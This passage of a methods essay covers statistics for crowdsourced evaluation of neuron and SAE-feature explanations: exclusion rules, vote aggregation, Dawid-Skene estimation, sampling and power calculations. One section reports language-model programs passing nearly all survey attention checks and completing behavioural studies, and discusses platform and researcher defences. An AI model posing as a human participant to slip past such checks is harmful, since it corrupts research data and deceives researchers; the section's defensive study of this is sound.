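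A researcher who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the results can also raise the chance of a false positive without meaning to. Requiring raters to pass four of five attention checks is defensible, and so is requiring all five. Minimum times of 90 and 135 seconds are both defensible too. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher compares them using all the data, then using only the 57% that pass the filters, and reports whichever result is significant. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. It would be nearly 10% if the two tests were independent, but they share much of their data. Trying more rules raises the chance further.

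### Fixed rules, two analyses and a correction

The simplest protection is to write down the rules before collecting data, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2021. The rules should also cover when recruitment stops. In the 2023 study, recruitment continued for each network and type of reference image until 63 workers had passed the checks. This doesn't favour any network, because the stopping point depended on how many workers passed, not on how accurate they were. Fixing the rules in advance prevents researchers from choosing a convenient rule later, but it doesn't prevent a performance filter from raising the average.

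It helps to report results with and without exclusions. If B leads A in both analyses, readers needn't worry much about the choice of threshold. If B leads only after exclusions, the filter may have removed noise that hid a real difference, or it may have created a spurious one. Comparing the pass rates for A and B would help to tell which happened. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report this comparison for the 2023 study, but they released the rejected answers along with the accepted ones, so anyone can compare the rates.

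A third option is to keep everyone and estimate how much of the data is random. In a five-option test, suppose attentive people would answer every catch trial correctly and the actual accuracy on catch trials is 84%. Then 1 − g + 0.2g = 0.84, so g is 0.20. If the accuracy on SAE A's features is 56%, the corrected accuracy is

(0.56 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.65

This correction recovers the true value in the running example. With 60 workers and five catch trials each, the estimate of g is precise enough to be useful, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The correction removes the bias but not the extra noise, because it enlarges the margin of error by a factor of 1/(1 − g). It also assumes that people are as attentive on real trials as on catch trials, which may not hold if they give up when a feature makes no sense. More elaborate models estimate each rater's error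 rate separately and give careful raters more weight.

### Language models that pass the checks

Attention checks and exclusion rules assume that anyone who gets the obvious trials right is a person paying attention. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and language models are less prone to either. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking program on a language model, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Feature studies use repeated trials rather than survey questions, but *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) shows that such programs can also complete three typical behavioural experiments.

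The evidence that participants use language models is strongest for written answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and the text that 33% to 46% used a language model. They caution that other tasks may suit language models less well. Clicking on one of two photographs is probably quicker than asking a model, but describing what a feature's examples have in common is quite similar to writing a summary. In a pilot study for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

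It is less clear how often programs complete whole studies by themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran the same survey on seven platforms and counted how many respondents failed at least one of their five most effective checks. The share was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which they reached through the recruitment company CloudResearch. It was 2.4% among people tested in person, which was not significantly different from Prolific. People who paste text or look up answers can also fail the checks, so these figures are not exactly the share of AI respondents.

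A study funded by Prolific found far fewer suspicious responses. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool. The participants' high approval ratings may also partly explain the low figures. Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk.

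Unusual response times are weaker evidence. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets partly because of its response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual times do not imply bots, and Van der Stigchel and colleagues have since accepted that their markers were insufficient.

The effect of automated answers depends on the kind of program. The flagged responses in the Prolific-funded study showed poor comprehension and consistency, which suggests they came from simple scripts that choose answers blindly. Like random clickers, such scripts shrink the difference between methods and usually fail catch trials. A language model passes catch trials, and the high correlations between Claude's scores and Paulo and Belrose's suggest that it also does well on many real trials. A filter can therefore raise the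 share of answers that come from language models. If 15% of the accounts in a five-option intruder test use a language model, 20% click at random and 65% belong to attentive people, language models make up 19% of the accounts that pass "four of five".

Accounts that answer with a language model may disagree with people about which SAE is better. If B is easier for people by 5 points and A is easier for the language model by 4, B's lead in the filtered data falls to 3.3 points. Agreement between raters could rise, since copies of the same model tend to give the same answers, and the data would then look more reliable. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift in their survey. Respondents on Mechanical Turk rated the use of AI in surveys as significantly more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

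Platforms have responded mainly by checking accounts rather than individual answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, report that Prolific and CloudResearch keep a persistent identity for each participant, check devices and look for unusual patterns across studies. They argue that maintaining a credible account would be hard even for a program that can pass one survey. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* (2026) documents irregularities in data from Prolific and warns against relying on even the most reputable platforms for these checks.

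Researchers can add their own checks. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing them from study to study, because the only program that evaded all their checks had a designer who knew them in advance. Their most effective single check measured how people type, so a feature study that collects only clicks would need to add a written question to use it.

Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Anyone who now repeats one of the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues has to recruit from a different pool of workers, with different qualifications and probably a different pass rate. Unless the new study also retests some of the old features, it will be hard to tell whether a change in accuracy comes from the workers or the networks.

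## How should several noisy judgments of the same item be combined?

Even attentive raters disagree, so a study has to combine their answers into one number per item. The best way to do this depends on whether anyone knows the right answer.

In an intruder test, the researchers know the right answer. They want to estimate how often people find the intruder, and the mean measures this directly. If four of five raters are right, the score is 80%. A majority vote counts an item as correct when more than half of the raters are right, which changes the scale. With five independent raters, a feature that people get right 80% of the time is marked correct 94% of the time, and a feature at 95% is nearly always marked correct, so a difference of 15 points shrinks to 6. In the middle of the range, the vote widens differences, so 65% and 70% become 76% and 84%. This is one reason not to compare SPINE's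 accuracies, which are for majority answers, with the 64% in Paulo and Belrose's study, which is a mean.

The mean also suits ratings on a scale. If every rater sees features from both methods, subtracting each rater's average before combining the ratings removes differences in strictness.

Other studies ask questions that the researchers can't answer themselves. For example, to test whether "goats" is a good explanation of a neuron, raters have to mark which photographs contain goats. Their votes are evidence about whether each photograph contains a goat, and taking the mean is often a poor way to use that evidence.

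### Three votes on one photograph

Suppose two of three raters see a goat in a photograph. The mean of their judgments is 0.67, and the majority vote is 1. Bayesian aggregation gives the probability that the photograph shows a goat, which also depends on how often raters make mistakes and how common goats are.

Let η be the raters' error rate and π the prior, meaning the share of photographs that show a goat. If k of m raters answer "yes", then

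A = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ

B = (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

probability of a goat = A / (A + B)

A is the probability of a goat and these votes, and B is the probability of no goat and the same votes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers get about 23% of such questions wrong, and used a prior of 5%. For two "yes" votes and one "no", A is 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.0068 and B is 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.0387, so the probability of a goat, A/(A + B), is only 15%.

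| "Yes" votes out of three | Mean | Majority vote | Bayesian, prior 5% | Bayesian, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 15% | 77% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 97% |

Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a goat by (1 − η)/η, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Two "yes" votes and one "no" therefore give the same odds as a single "yes".

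The error rate matters a great deal. With more careful raters, who are wrong only 13% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 6.7. If goats appear in 1% of the photographs, two unanimous "yes" votes give a 31% probability that a photograph contains a goat, and three give 75%. If goats appear in half of the photographs, two unanimous "yes" votes give 98%.

### Why rare concepts need more raters

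Suppose a rater with a 23% error rate looks for goats in 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show one. The rater correctly marks about 38 of those 50 but also wrongly marks about 218 of the other 950, so only 15% of the marked photographs show a goat. If 500 of the photographs showed goats, the same rater would mark 385 correctly and 115 wrongly, and 77% of the marked photographs would show a goat. The rater's error rate is the same in both cases, but when a concept is rare, there are more photographs without it that can be marked by mistake.

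Oikarinen and colleagues score an explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept, and these false alarms reduce that correlation. The table shows how much of the true correlation remains under each rule if raters err independently 23% of the time, their errors are unrelated to the neuron, and the Bayesian rule uses the correct prior.

| Photographs with the concept | Raters | Mean | Majority vote | Bayesian |
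|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 74% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 9 | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 5% | 3 | 44% | 42% | 58% |
| 5% | 9 | 64% | 74% | 89% |
| 1% | 3 | 22% | 21% | 36% |
| 1% | 9 | 36% | 45% | 81% |

The choice of rule hardly matters for a common concept. But when a concept appears in 1% of photographs, the Bayesian rule with nine raters preserves more than twice as much of the correlation as the mean does, because it gives almost no weight to one or two stray "yes" votes.

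Noise can bias a comparison of methods even if the raters treat every method alike. Suppose two explanations each have a true correlation of 0.30 with their neurons, but one names a concept found in 5% of photographs and the other a concept found in 1%. With three raters and a majority vote, they would score about 0.13 and 0.06, respectively. A method that tends to produce more specific explanations would therefore look about half as good only because of the raters' mistakes.

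### When the raters' error rates are unknown

Bayesian aggregation with a single known error rate treats all raters as equally accurate. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a more flexible approach in 1979, for medical records on which clinicians disagreed. Their model gives each rater separate error rates for "yes" and "no" items and estimates these together with the true answers. For "yes" or "no" questions, it works as follows:

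1. For each item, take the share of "yes" votes as a first guess at the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Estimate the prior as the average of these probabilities.
3. Treat the probabilities as if they were correct, and calculate how often each rater says "yes" to true "yes" items and "no" to true "no" items. An item with a probability of 0.67 counts as two thirds of a "yes" item and one third of a "no" item.
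4. Put the prior and each rater's own error rates into the Bayesian formula to get new probabilities for all the items.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two raters from the agreement tables, judge 200 items with a colleague, Carla. The correct answer is "yes" for half the items. Ana and Ben are wrong 10% of the time and Carla 40%, but the researchers don't know this. If the votes occur in exactly the proportions these error rates imply, the first round estimates error rates of 20% for Ana and Ben and 28% for Carla. Carla disagrees with the consensus more often than the others do, so her votes count for less in the next round, which gives estimates of 15% for Ana and Ben and 35% for Carla. Further rounds bring the estimates close to the true rates. One vote from Ana then counts for more than five matching votes from raters like Carla, because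 hers multiplies the odds of that answer by 9 and the five together multiply them by 7.6.

Two raters aren't enough to fit this model. Their answers can form four patterns, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prior and two error rates per rater). Three raters give seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns. Each rater must also answer enough questions. After 15 answers, an estimated accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish Ana from an average rater. The method therefore suits a study with a few people who each judge hundreds of items much better than one with hundreds of crowdworkers who each do a single short task.

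A more serious weakness is that the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If two of three accounts answer with the same language model, they will agree closely, and the procedure will estimate that they are more accurate than the human. Bayesian aggregation with a fixed error rate wouldn't give them extra weight, but it would still count their shared mistakes as independent votes.

### Which photographs to show

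The correlation that Oikarinen and colleagues use covers a neuron's whole range of activations. For example, a neuron might be active on all dogs but most strongly on poodles. An explanation that mentions only poodles would pass a test that uses only the strongest activations, but it would score lower on the correlation because the neuron is also active on many photographs of other dogs.

Measuring it in full is expensive because the collection, the ImageNet validation set, has 50,000 photographs, and labelling all of them for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample doesn't work either. A single ImageNet category has only 50 photographs in the set, so a random sample of 180 would contain none of them 84% of the time.

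To see which photographs matter, write the correlation as an average over all of them:

correlation = average of (standardised activation × standardised concept)

Standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For a concept in 0.1% of photographs, the standardised value is about 31.6 where the concept is present and −0.03 where it is absent. A photograph with the concept therefore contributes about a thousand times as much as an equally active one without it. Ideally, researchers would sample photographs in proportion to the size of their contribution, but they would need to know which ones contain the concept before the raters had judged them.

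Oikarinen and colleagues instead use SigLIP, a vision-language model, to estimate how well each photograph matches the explanation. They draw 80% of the sample in proportion to each photograph's predicted contribution, based on these estimates, and 20% uniformly at random from the whole collection. They then weight each photograph to correct for the uneven sampling, so one that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. Because of the 20% share, every photograph is at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so no weight exceeds 5. Without that share, a matching photograph that SigLIP had overlooked could be drawn very rarely but with a very large weight.

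According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this sampling method reduces the number of photographs needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian aggregation reduces the number of ratings per photograph by a factor of about 3. The reduction from sampling depends on whether SigLIP can recognise the concept. The table shows the average relative error in the correlation estimated from 180 photographs, in a simulation without rater errors. The first column is the probability that SigLIP scores a photograph with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

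| SigLIP's accuracy | Neurons | Error, random sample | Error, guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling cuts the error to less than a seventh of that from random sampling for the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly, but barely reduces it for the tenth of the neurons in the first row. Sampling by the neuron's activations alone also improves considerably on random sampling, though less than guided sampling does.

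### How well do we know the error rate?

The estimate of 23% comes from a calibration study in which Oikarinen and colleagues compared crowdworkers' judgments with ImageNet's own labels, which served as the correct answers. They chose 10 neurons from ResNet-50, an image network, and showed the workers 600 photographs for each neuron. Nine workers judged each photograph, for a total of 54,000 judgments.

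The 23% error rate is not very firm. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated it at 13% from a smaller calibration with five neurons and 300 photographs each. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" votes mean a 66% chance that the concept is present if the error rate is 23%, but a 94% chance if it is 13%. Some of the apparent errors also come from mistakes and ambiguities in ImageNet's labels, which the researchers tried to limit by choosing categories that seemed clear.

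The agreement figures point to a bigger problem, which is that the workers must have shared some of their errors, presumably because some photographs mislead most people. Fleiss's kappa was 0.395 in the calibration study. If every worker had erred independently on 23% of the photographs, two workers would have agreed 65% of the time, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.29, whatever share of the photographs contained the concept.

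The researchers also fitted a model in which the error rate differs from photograph to photograph. The fitted model implies that on about one photograph in eight, more than half of all workers would give the wrong answer. Adding raters doesn't help on those photographs, because it makes a wrong majority more likely. This model is more realistic than the simple one, but it produced slightly worse scores. The researchers aren't sure why, but suspect that nine ratings are too few to estimate an error rate for each photograph.

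Using better raters would help more than changing the formula that combines their judgments. When three of the researchers judged 150 photographs for each of the 10 neurons, their kappa was 0.774, about twice that of the crowdworkers.

### Raters or photographs?

A researcher with a fixed budget can collect more photographs, which reduces sampling error, or more votes on each photograph, which reduces how much rating errors weaken the correlation. This weakening doesn't shrink as the number of photographs grows, so it matters most when the sample is already large. In the calibration data, one or a few votes per photograph worked best for small budgets, and more votes worked better for larger ones.

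The researchers could afford about $2.20 per explanation. At $0.004 per judgment, they chose to have three raters judge each of 180 photographs, for a total of 540 judgments and $2.16. The calibration study predicted an average error in the correlation of about 25% when every photograph has the same 5% prior, and 20% when SigLIP supplies a separate prior for each.

The second option mixes human and machine judgment. If SigLIP gives a 90% probability that a photograph shows a goat, one "no" vote lowers it only to 73%. The mixture was more accurate on the calibration data, but the neurons there represented ordinary ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognises well. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgments per explanation with the fixed prior, so on this kind of material the 540 purely human judgments in the main study were probably less accurate than SigLIP alone.

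### Five methods of explaining neurons

The main study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, for a total of 1,000 explanations at a cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations performed best. It looks for concepts whose presence predicts a neuron's activation over its whole range, and uses SigLIP to identify which photographs contain each concept. CLIP-Dissect also matches activations to a list of concepts, but with a different vision-language model, and INVERT uses labelled photographs. DnD and MAIA use language models to write free-form descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* promotes DnD.

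The table gives the average correlations with their standard errors. "Fixed" means a prior of 5% for every photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
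| DnD | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

Linear Explanations comes first in all four columns and under a simple majority vote, but its lead depends heavily on the prior. On ViT-B-16, it beats CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with SigLIP's prior and by only 0.008 with the fixed one. The lower ranks change too, with MAIA moving from last to third and DnD from third to last.

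The larger lead for Linear Explanations may be inflated. The method chooses a concept because SigLIP's labels for it match the neuron's activations, so if those labels also influence the final score, SigLIP's mistakes can count in the method's favour. The larger lead could also be real, if SigLIP corrects mistakes by the three noisy raters that had obscured it. The calibration study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured how accurate the scores were on average and not whether they favoured one method. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 is a successor of the same model and may well make similar mistakes.

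The fixed prior is the fairer test, although SigLIP still influenced it by selecting the photographs. The weights should remove any systematic advantage from that selection, but concepts that SigLIP recognises still get more precise scores.

A lead of one method over another is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice the standard error of the difference between them. If the two methods' errors are independent, that standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, it is √(0.011² + 0.009²) = 0.014. The lead with the fixed prior is 0.024, or 1.7 times the standard error, so it is not significant at the 5% level. The table gives each lead with the fixed prior, followed by its ratio in brackets.

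| Lead of Linear Explanations over | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.024 (1.7) | 0.008 (0.5) | 0.016 (1.4) |
| INVERT | 0.028 (1.9) | 0.038 (2.1) | 0.033 (2.8) |
| DnD | 0.025 (1.8) | 0.033 (1.9) | 0.029 (2.6) |
| MAIA | 0.039 (2.6) | 0.046 (2.7) | 0.042 (3.8) |

Five of Linear Explanations' eight leads on single networks are not statistically significant. Averaged over both networks, it is clearly ahead of INVERT, DnD and MAIA, but not clearly ahead of CLIP-Dissect. With SigLIP's prior, every lead is more than three times its standard error.

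The researchers' own tests support the same conclusion about CLIP-Dissect, but their p-values don't match their standard errors. They report p = 0.008 from a two-sample t-test for its lead over INVERT on ResNet-50 with the fixed prior. The published means and standard errors give about 0.06, or 0.03 for a one-sided test, and rounding can't explain the difference. Other p-values are too large, so the errors don't consistently favour the winner.

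Some of the evidence for Linear Explanations does not depend on raters. The researchers used the explanations from every method except MAIA to find neurons that could recognise categories from other image collections. The neurons chosen using Linear Explanations did best on average on all three collections, though on one they beat those from CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. Members of the team developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD. The crowdworkers had no reason to favour any of these, since they saw only an explanation and 15 photographs at a time, but the team chose the measure of success. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, which is also what the correlation measures.

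The paper attributes the weak results of DnD and MAIA partly to overly specific descriptions. These name rarer concepts, so rater errors may have lowered their scores more. Some of MAIA's descriptions, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were also impossible to judge. These may be one reason kappa in the main study was only 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16, although kappa also falls when most answers are "no".

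A paired analysis could make better use of the same data. All five methods explained the same neurons, and a neuron that is active on both trains and insects will be hard for any of them to describe in a single phrase. Averaging each method separately leaves these differences between neurons in the standard error. Subtracting one method's score from the other's, neuron by neuron, removes whatever the two scores have in common:

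variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the methods' scores across neurons. If r is about 0.5 or more, the average lead over CLIP-Dissect is significant. For the lead on ViT-B-16 alone to be significant, r would have to be about 0.96, which is hardly possible with scores this noisy. r can't be calculated from the published averages.

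Researchers can't use that shortcut in the running example, because SAEs A and B produce different features, not different explanations of the same features. They could pair only the features that have a counterpart in the other dictionary, and those may not be typical of either dictionary.

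## How many features, and how many judgments of each, does a comparison need?

SAEs A and B contain different features, so researchers comparing them estimate each SAE's mean accuracy from a separate sample of features. Each estimate has a margin of error, which researchers can reduce by testing more features or by collecting more judgments of each feature. For the same total number of judgments, the two methods can give very different precision.

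### The variance of a mean score

Suppose researchers draw F features at random from one dictionary and collect J judgments of each. Let σ²_F again be the between-feature variance of the true accuracies, and let σ²_W be the within-feature variance, which is the error variance of a single judgment. Averaging J judgments divides σ²_W by J, so

variance of one feature's score = σ²_F + σ²_W/J

Averaging over F features divides both parts by F:

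variance of the mean = σ²_F/F + σ²_W/(FJ)

More features reduce both terms, whereas more judgments reduce only the second.

For right-or-wrong answers with a mean accuracy of P, the total variance is again P(1 − P), so

σ²_W = P(1 − P) − σ²_F

This gives 0.2275 − 0.09 = 0.1375 for SAE A and 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 for SAE B. This shortcut doesn't work for ratings on a scale, so researchers have to measure both variances.

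*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a language model's benchmark score in the same way, with questions in place of features and repeated answers in place of judgments. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, and the corresponding limit for repeated judgments of SAE A's features is 60%.

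This first version of the formula leaves out variation between raters because it treats every judgment as coming from a new person and a new trial. Each rater usually judges many features, so the sample sizes below are minimums. Comparing methods, rather than two particular dictionaries, also requires accounting for variation between training runs.

### From a variance to a number of features

The variance of the difference between the two means is the sum of their variances. Using A's slightly larger within-feature variance for both SAEs keeps the formula simple and errs on the side of caution:

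standard error of the difference = √(2(σ²_F + σ²_W/J)/F)

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short by bad luck. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for F gives

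F = 15.7 × (σ²_F + σ²_W/J) / δ²

where 15.7 is twice the square of 2.80. With ten judgments per feature and a difference of 5 points, F is 15.7 × (0.09 + 0.01375) / 0.0025, or about 650 features from each SAE.

| Judgments per feature | Features per SAE, 5-point difference | Features per SAE, 10-point difference | Judgments per SAE, 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,430 | 360 | 1,430 |
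| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,990 |
| 5 | 740 | 185 | 3,690 |
| 10 | 650 | 165 | 6,520 |
| 30 | 595 | 150 | 17,820 |
| Unlimited | 565 | 140 | – |

Using B's own within-feature variance would lower the first figure from 1,430 to about 1,370 and the others by less than 3%. The size of the difference to be detected matters far more, because the number of features needed is inversely proportional to its square. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes a quarter as many features as detecting 5, and detecting 2.5 points takes four times as many, or about 2,600 per SAE with ten judgments each.

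The formula also works in the other direction. For a given design, the minimum detectable difference is

δ = √(15.7 × (σ²_F + σ²_W/J) / F)

With 50 features per SAE and ten judgments of each, or 1,000 judgments in total, the minimum detectable difference is 18 percentage points. B would need a true accuracy of 83% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead over A. Unlimited judgments of the same features would only reduce the minimum to 17 points.

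If B's true lead is 5 points, this study has a power of only 12%. A significant result would also be misleading, because the observed lead must be at least 12.6 points, two and a half times the true lead, to be significant. About one significant result in 40 would favour A. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn about both errors in research on language processing. They add that if researchers publish only significant results, a literature of small studies will systematically exaggerate effects.

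### Choosing the numbers to put in

The required number of features depends on the between-feature standard deviation, which is assumed here to be 0.30. The table shows how many features per SAE are needed to detect a 5-point difference under other assumptions, with mean accuracy still at 65%.

| Standard deviation between features | 1 judgment | 5 judgments | 10 judgments | 30 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
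| 0.10 | 1,430 | 335 | 200 | 110 |
| 0.20 | 1,430 | 485 | 370 | 290 |
| 0.30 | 1,430 | 740 | 650 | 595 |
| 0.35 | 1,430 | 900 | 835 | 790 |

The first column doesn't change because, with one judgment per feature, only the total variance matters, and for a right-or-wrong answer that depends only on the mean accuracy. Any increase in between-feature variance is matched by an equal decrease in within-feature variance. Researchers who don't know how much their features differ can therefore plan a study with one judgment per feature, but with ten judgments per feature they could need anywhere from 200 to 835 features.

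Researchers also have to choose δ, and a small pilot study can estimate it only roughly. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends taking δ from such a pilot in studies where people choose between the outputs of two models. In Lee's worked example, people prefer one model in 56% of 50 pilot judgments, so the planned sample is 731 judgments for 90% power. The 95% confidence interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true figure were 70%, about 66 judgments would be enough. If it were 53%, the study would need about 2,900, and if it were 50%, there would be no preference to detect.

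A pilot for the running example has the same problem. With 50 features per SAE and ten judgments of each, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, which is more than the true difference. The researchers would probably continue only if B looked promising, so the pilots that lead to a full study tend to overestimate its lead. Half of all pilots this size would show a lead of more than 5 points, and the average lead among those would be about 10. A team that planned for a 10-point difference would test 163 features per SAE and have only a 29% chance of detecting the true difference.

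The variance of the same pilot's 100 per-feature scores estimates σ²_F + σ²_W/J. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the estimate will usually be within about 30% of the true value. The required number of features for a given δ is then also uncertain by about 30%, which is good enough for planning. The pilot also shows how long each judgment takes and whether raters understand the instructions.

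A better choice for δ is the smallest difference that would matter to someone, for instance the smallest lead that would justify using B if it costs twice as much to train. Card and colleagues recommend calculating the power for several values if nobody can agree on one. They also advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, which only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the true difference is.

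### More features or more judgments?

Suppose the researchers can afford 500 judgments per SAE. The way they divide these between features determines what the study can detect.

| Features per SAE | Judgments of each | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 18 points |
| 100 | 5 | 14 points |
| 250 | 2 | 10 points |
| 500 | 1 | 8 points |

A total of 500 judgments spread across 50 features estimates the mean only as precisely as one judgment each of 110 features. After five judgments per feature, variation among judgments of the same feature accounts for less than a quarter of the variance of a feature's score, so further judgments of the same features can't help much.

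If the number of judgments is the only cost, one judgment per feature is always the most efficient choice. But a feature can have costs of its own. Someone may have to prepare its examples, write an explanation of it or, in a medical study, obtain tissue images that activate it. Let c_F be the cost of adding a feature and c_J the cost of one judgment. Each SAE then costs F(c_F + Jc_J), and for a fixed budget the variance of the mean is proportional to

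(σ²_F + σ²_W/J) × (c_F + Jc_J)

Setting the derivative with respect to J to zero gives the best number of judgments:

J = √((σ²_W/σ²_F) × (c_F/c_J))

In the running example, σ²_W/σ²_F is about 1.5. If a feature costs as much as a judgment, the best J is 1.2, which in practice means one. If it costs ten times as much, the best J is about four, and if it costs 100 times as much, about 12.

The exact number of judgments per feature isn't critical. If each judgment costs 10 cents and preparing each feature costs a dollar, detecting a 5-point difference costs about $1,090 per SAE with four judgments per feature, and only 1 or 2% more with three or five. It would cost $1,570 with one judgment per feature and $2,380 with 30. In an ordinary SAE study, software can collect the examples for thousands of features in one pass through the text. Preparing a feature is therefore probably cheap, which favors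 using few judgments per feature.

With only one judgment per feature, researchers can't tell how much of the variation comes from the features, so they can't calculate the reliability of the scores or help the next team plan. Collecting five or ten judgments of a random subset of features solves this with little extra work.

Giving more judgments to features that seem more informative is unlikely to help much. Lee studies a similar question in comparisons of language models, where some types of prompt might reveal a difference better than others. Lee proves that when the difference is spread thinly over many types, no division of the budget does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its natural share. The difference was spread this way in most of the data Lee examined.

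Assessing individual features takes a different study from comparing SAEs, with more judgments of each feature, because testing other features doesn't make a feature's score any more precise. With ten judgments, a feature with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 15 points. That is usually enough to show that it beats guessing. On a five-option test, five correct answers out of ten are significantly above chance, and this feature would reach that score 91% of the time. Ranking features takes many more judgments. Measuring this feature's accuracy to within 10 points takes about 87, and distinguishing it reliably from a feature with an accuracy of 80% takes about 135 of each.

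Each judgment should also use a new trial where possible. If all ten raters see the same trial, and trials vary in difficulty as much as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 0.15 within a feature), the required number of features rises from 650 to about 780. Software can draw new inputs for each judgment, so researchers can avoid this increase with almost no extra effort.

### Matched features

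When two methods explain the same neurons, pairing their scores removes part of the between-feature variance, which extra judgments can't do. If ρ is the correlation between the true accuracies within pairs, the study needs

number of pairs = 15.7 × ((1 − ρ)σ²_F + σ²_W/J) / δ²

| Correlation within pairs | 1 judgment | 5 judgments | 10 judgments | 30 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,430 | 740 | 650 | 595 |
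| 0.5 | 1,150 | 455 | 370 | 310 |
| 0.8 | 980 | 285 | 200 | 140 |

When the correlation is 0.8, collecting ten judgments of each feature instead of one reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of five, compared with a reduction by a factor of about two without pairing. Repeated judgments help more with pairing because pairing removes most of the variation between features, leaving mainly noise in the judgments.

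Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in pairs of language models that answered the same benchmark questions: the variation between repeated answers to a question was typically larger than the variation that remained between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if two models with an accuracy near 50% each give one answer per problem and the analysis ignores the pairing, they must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

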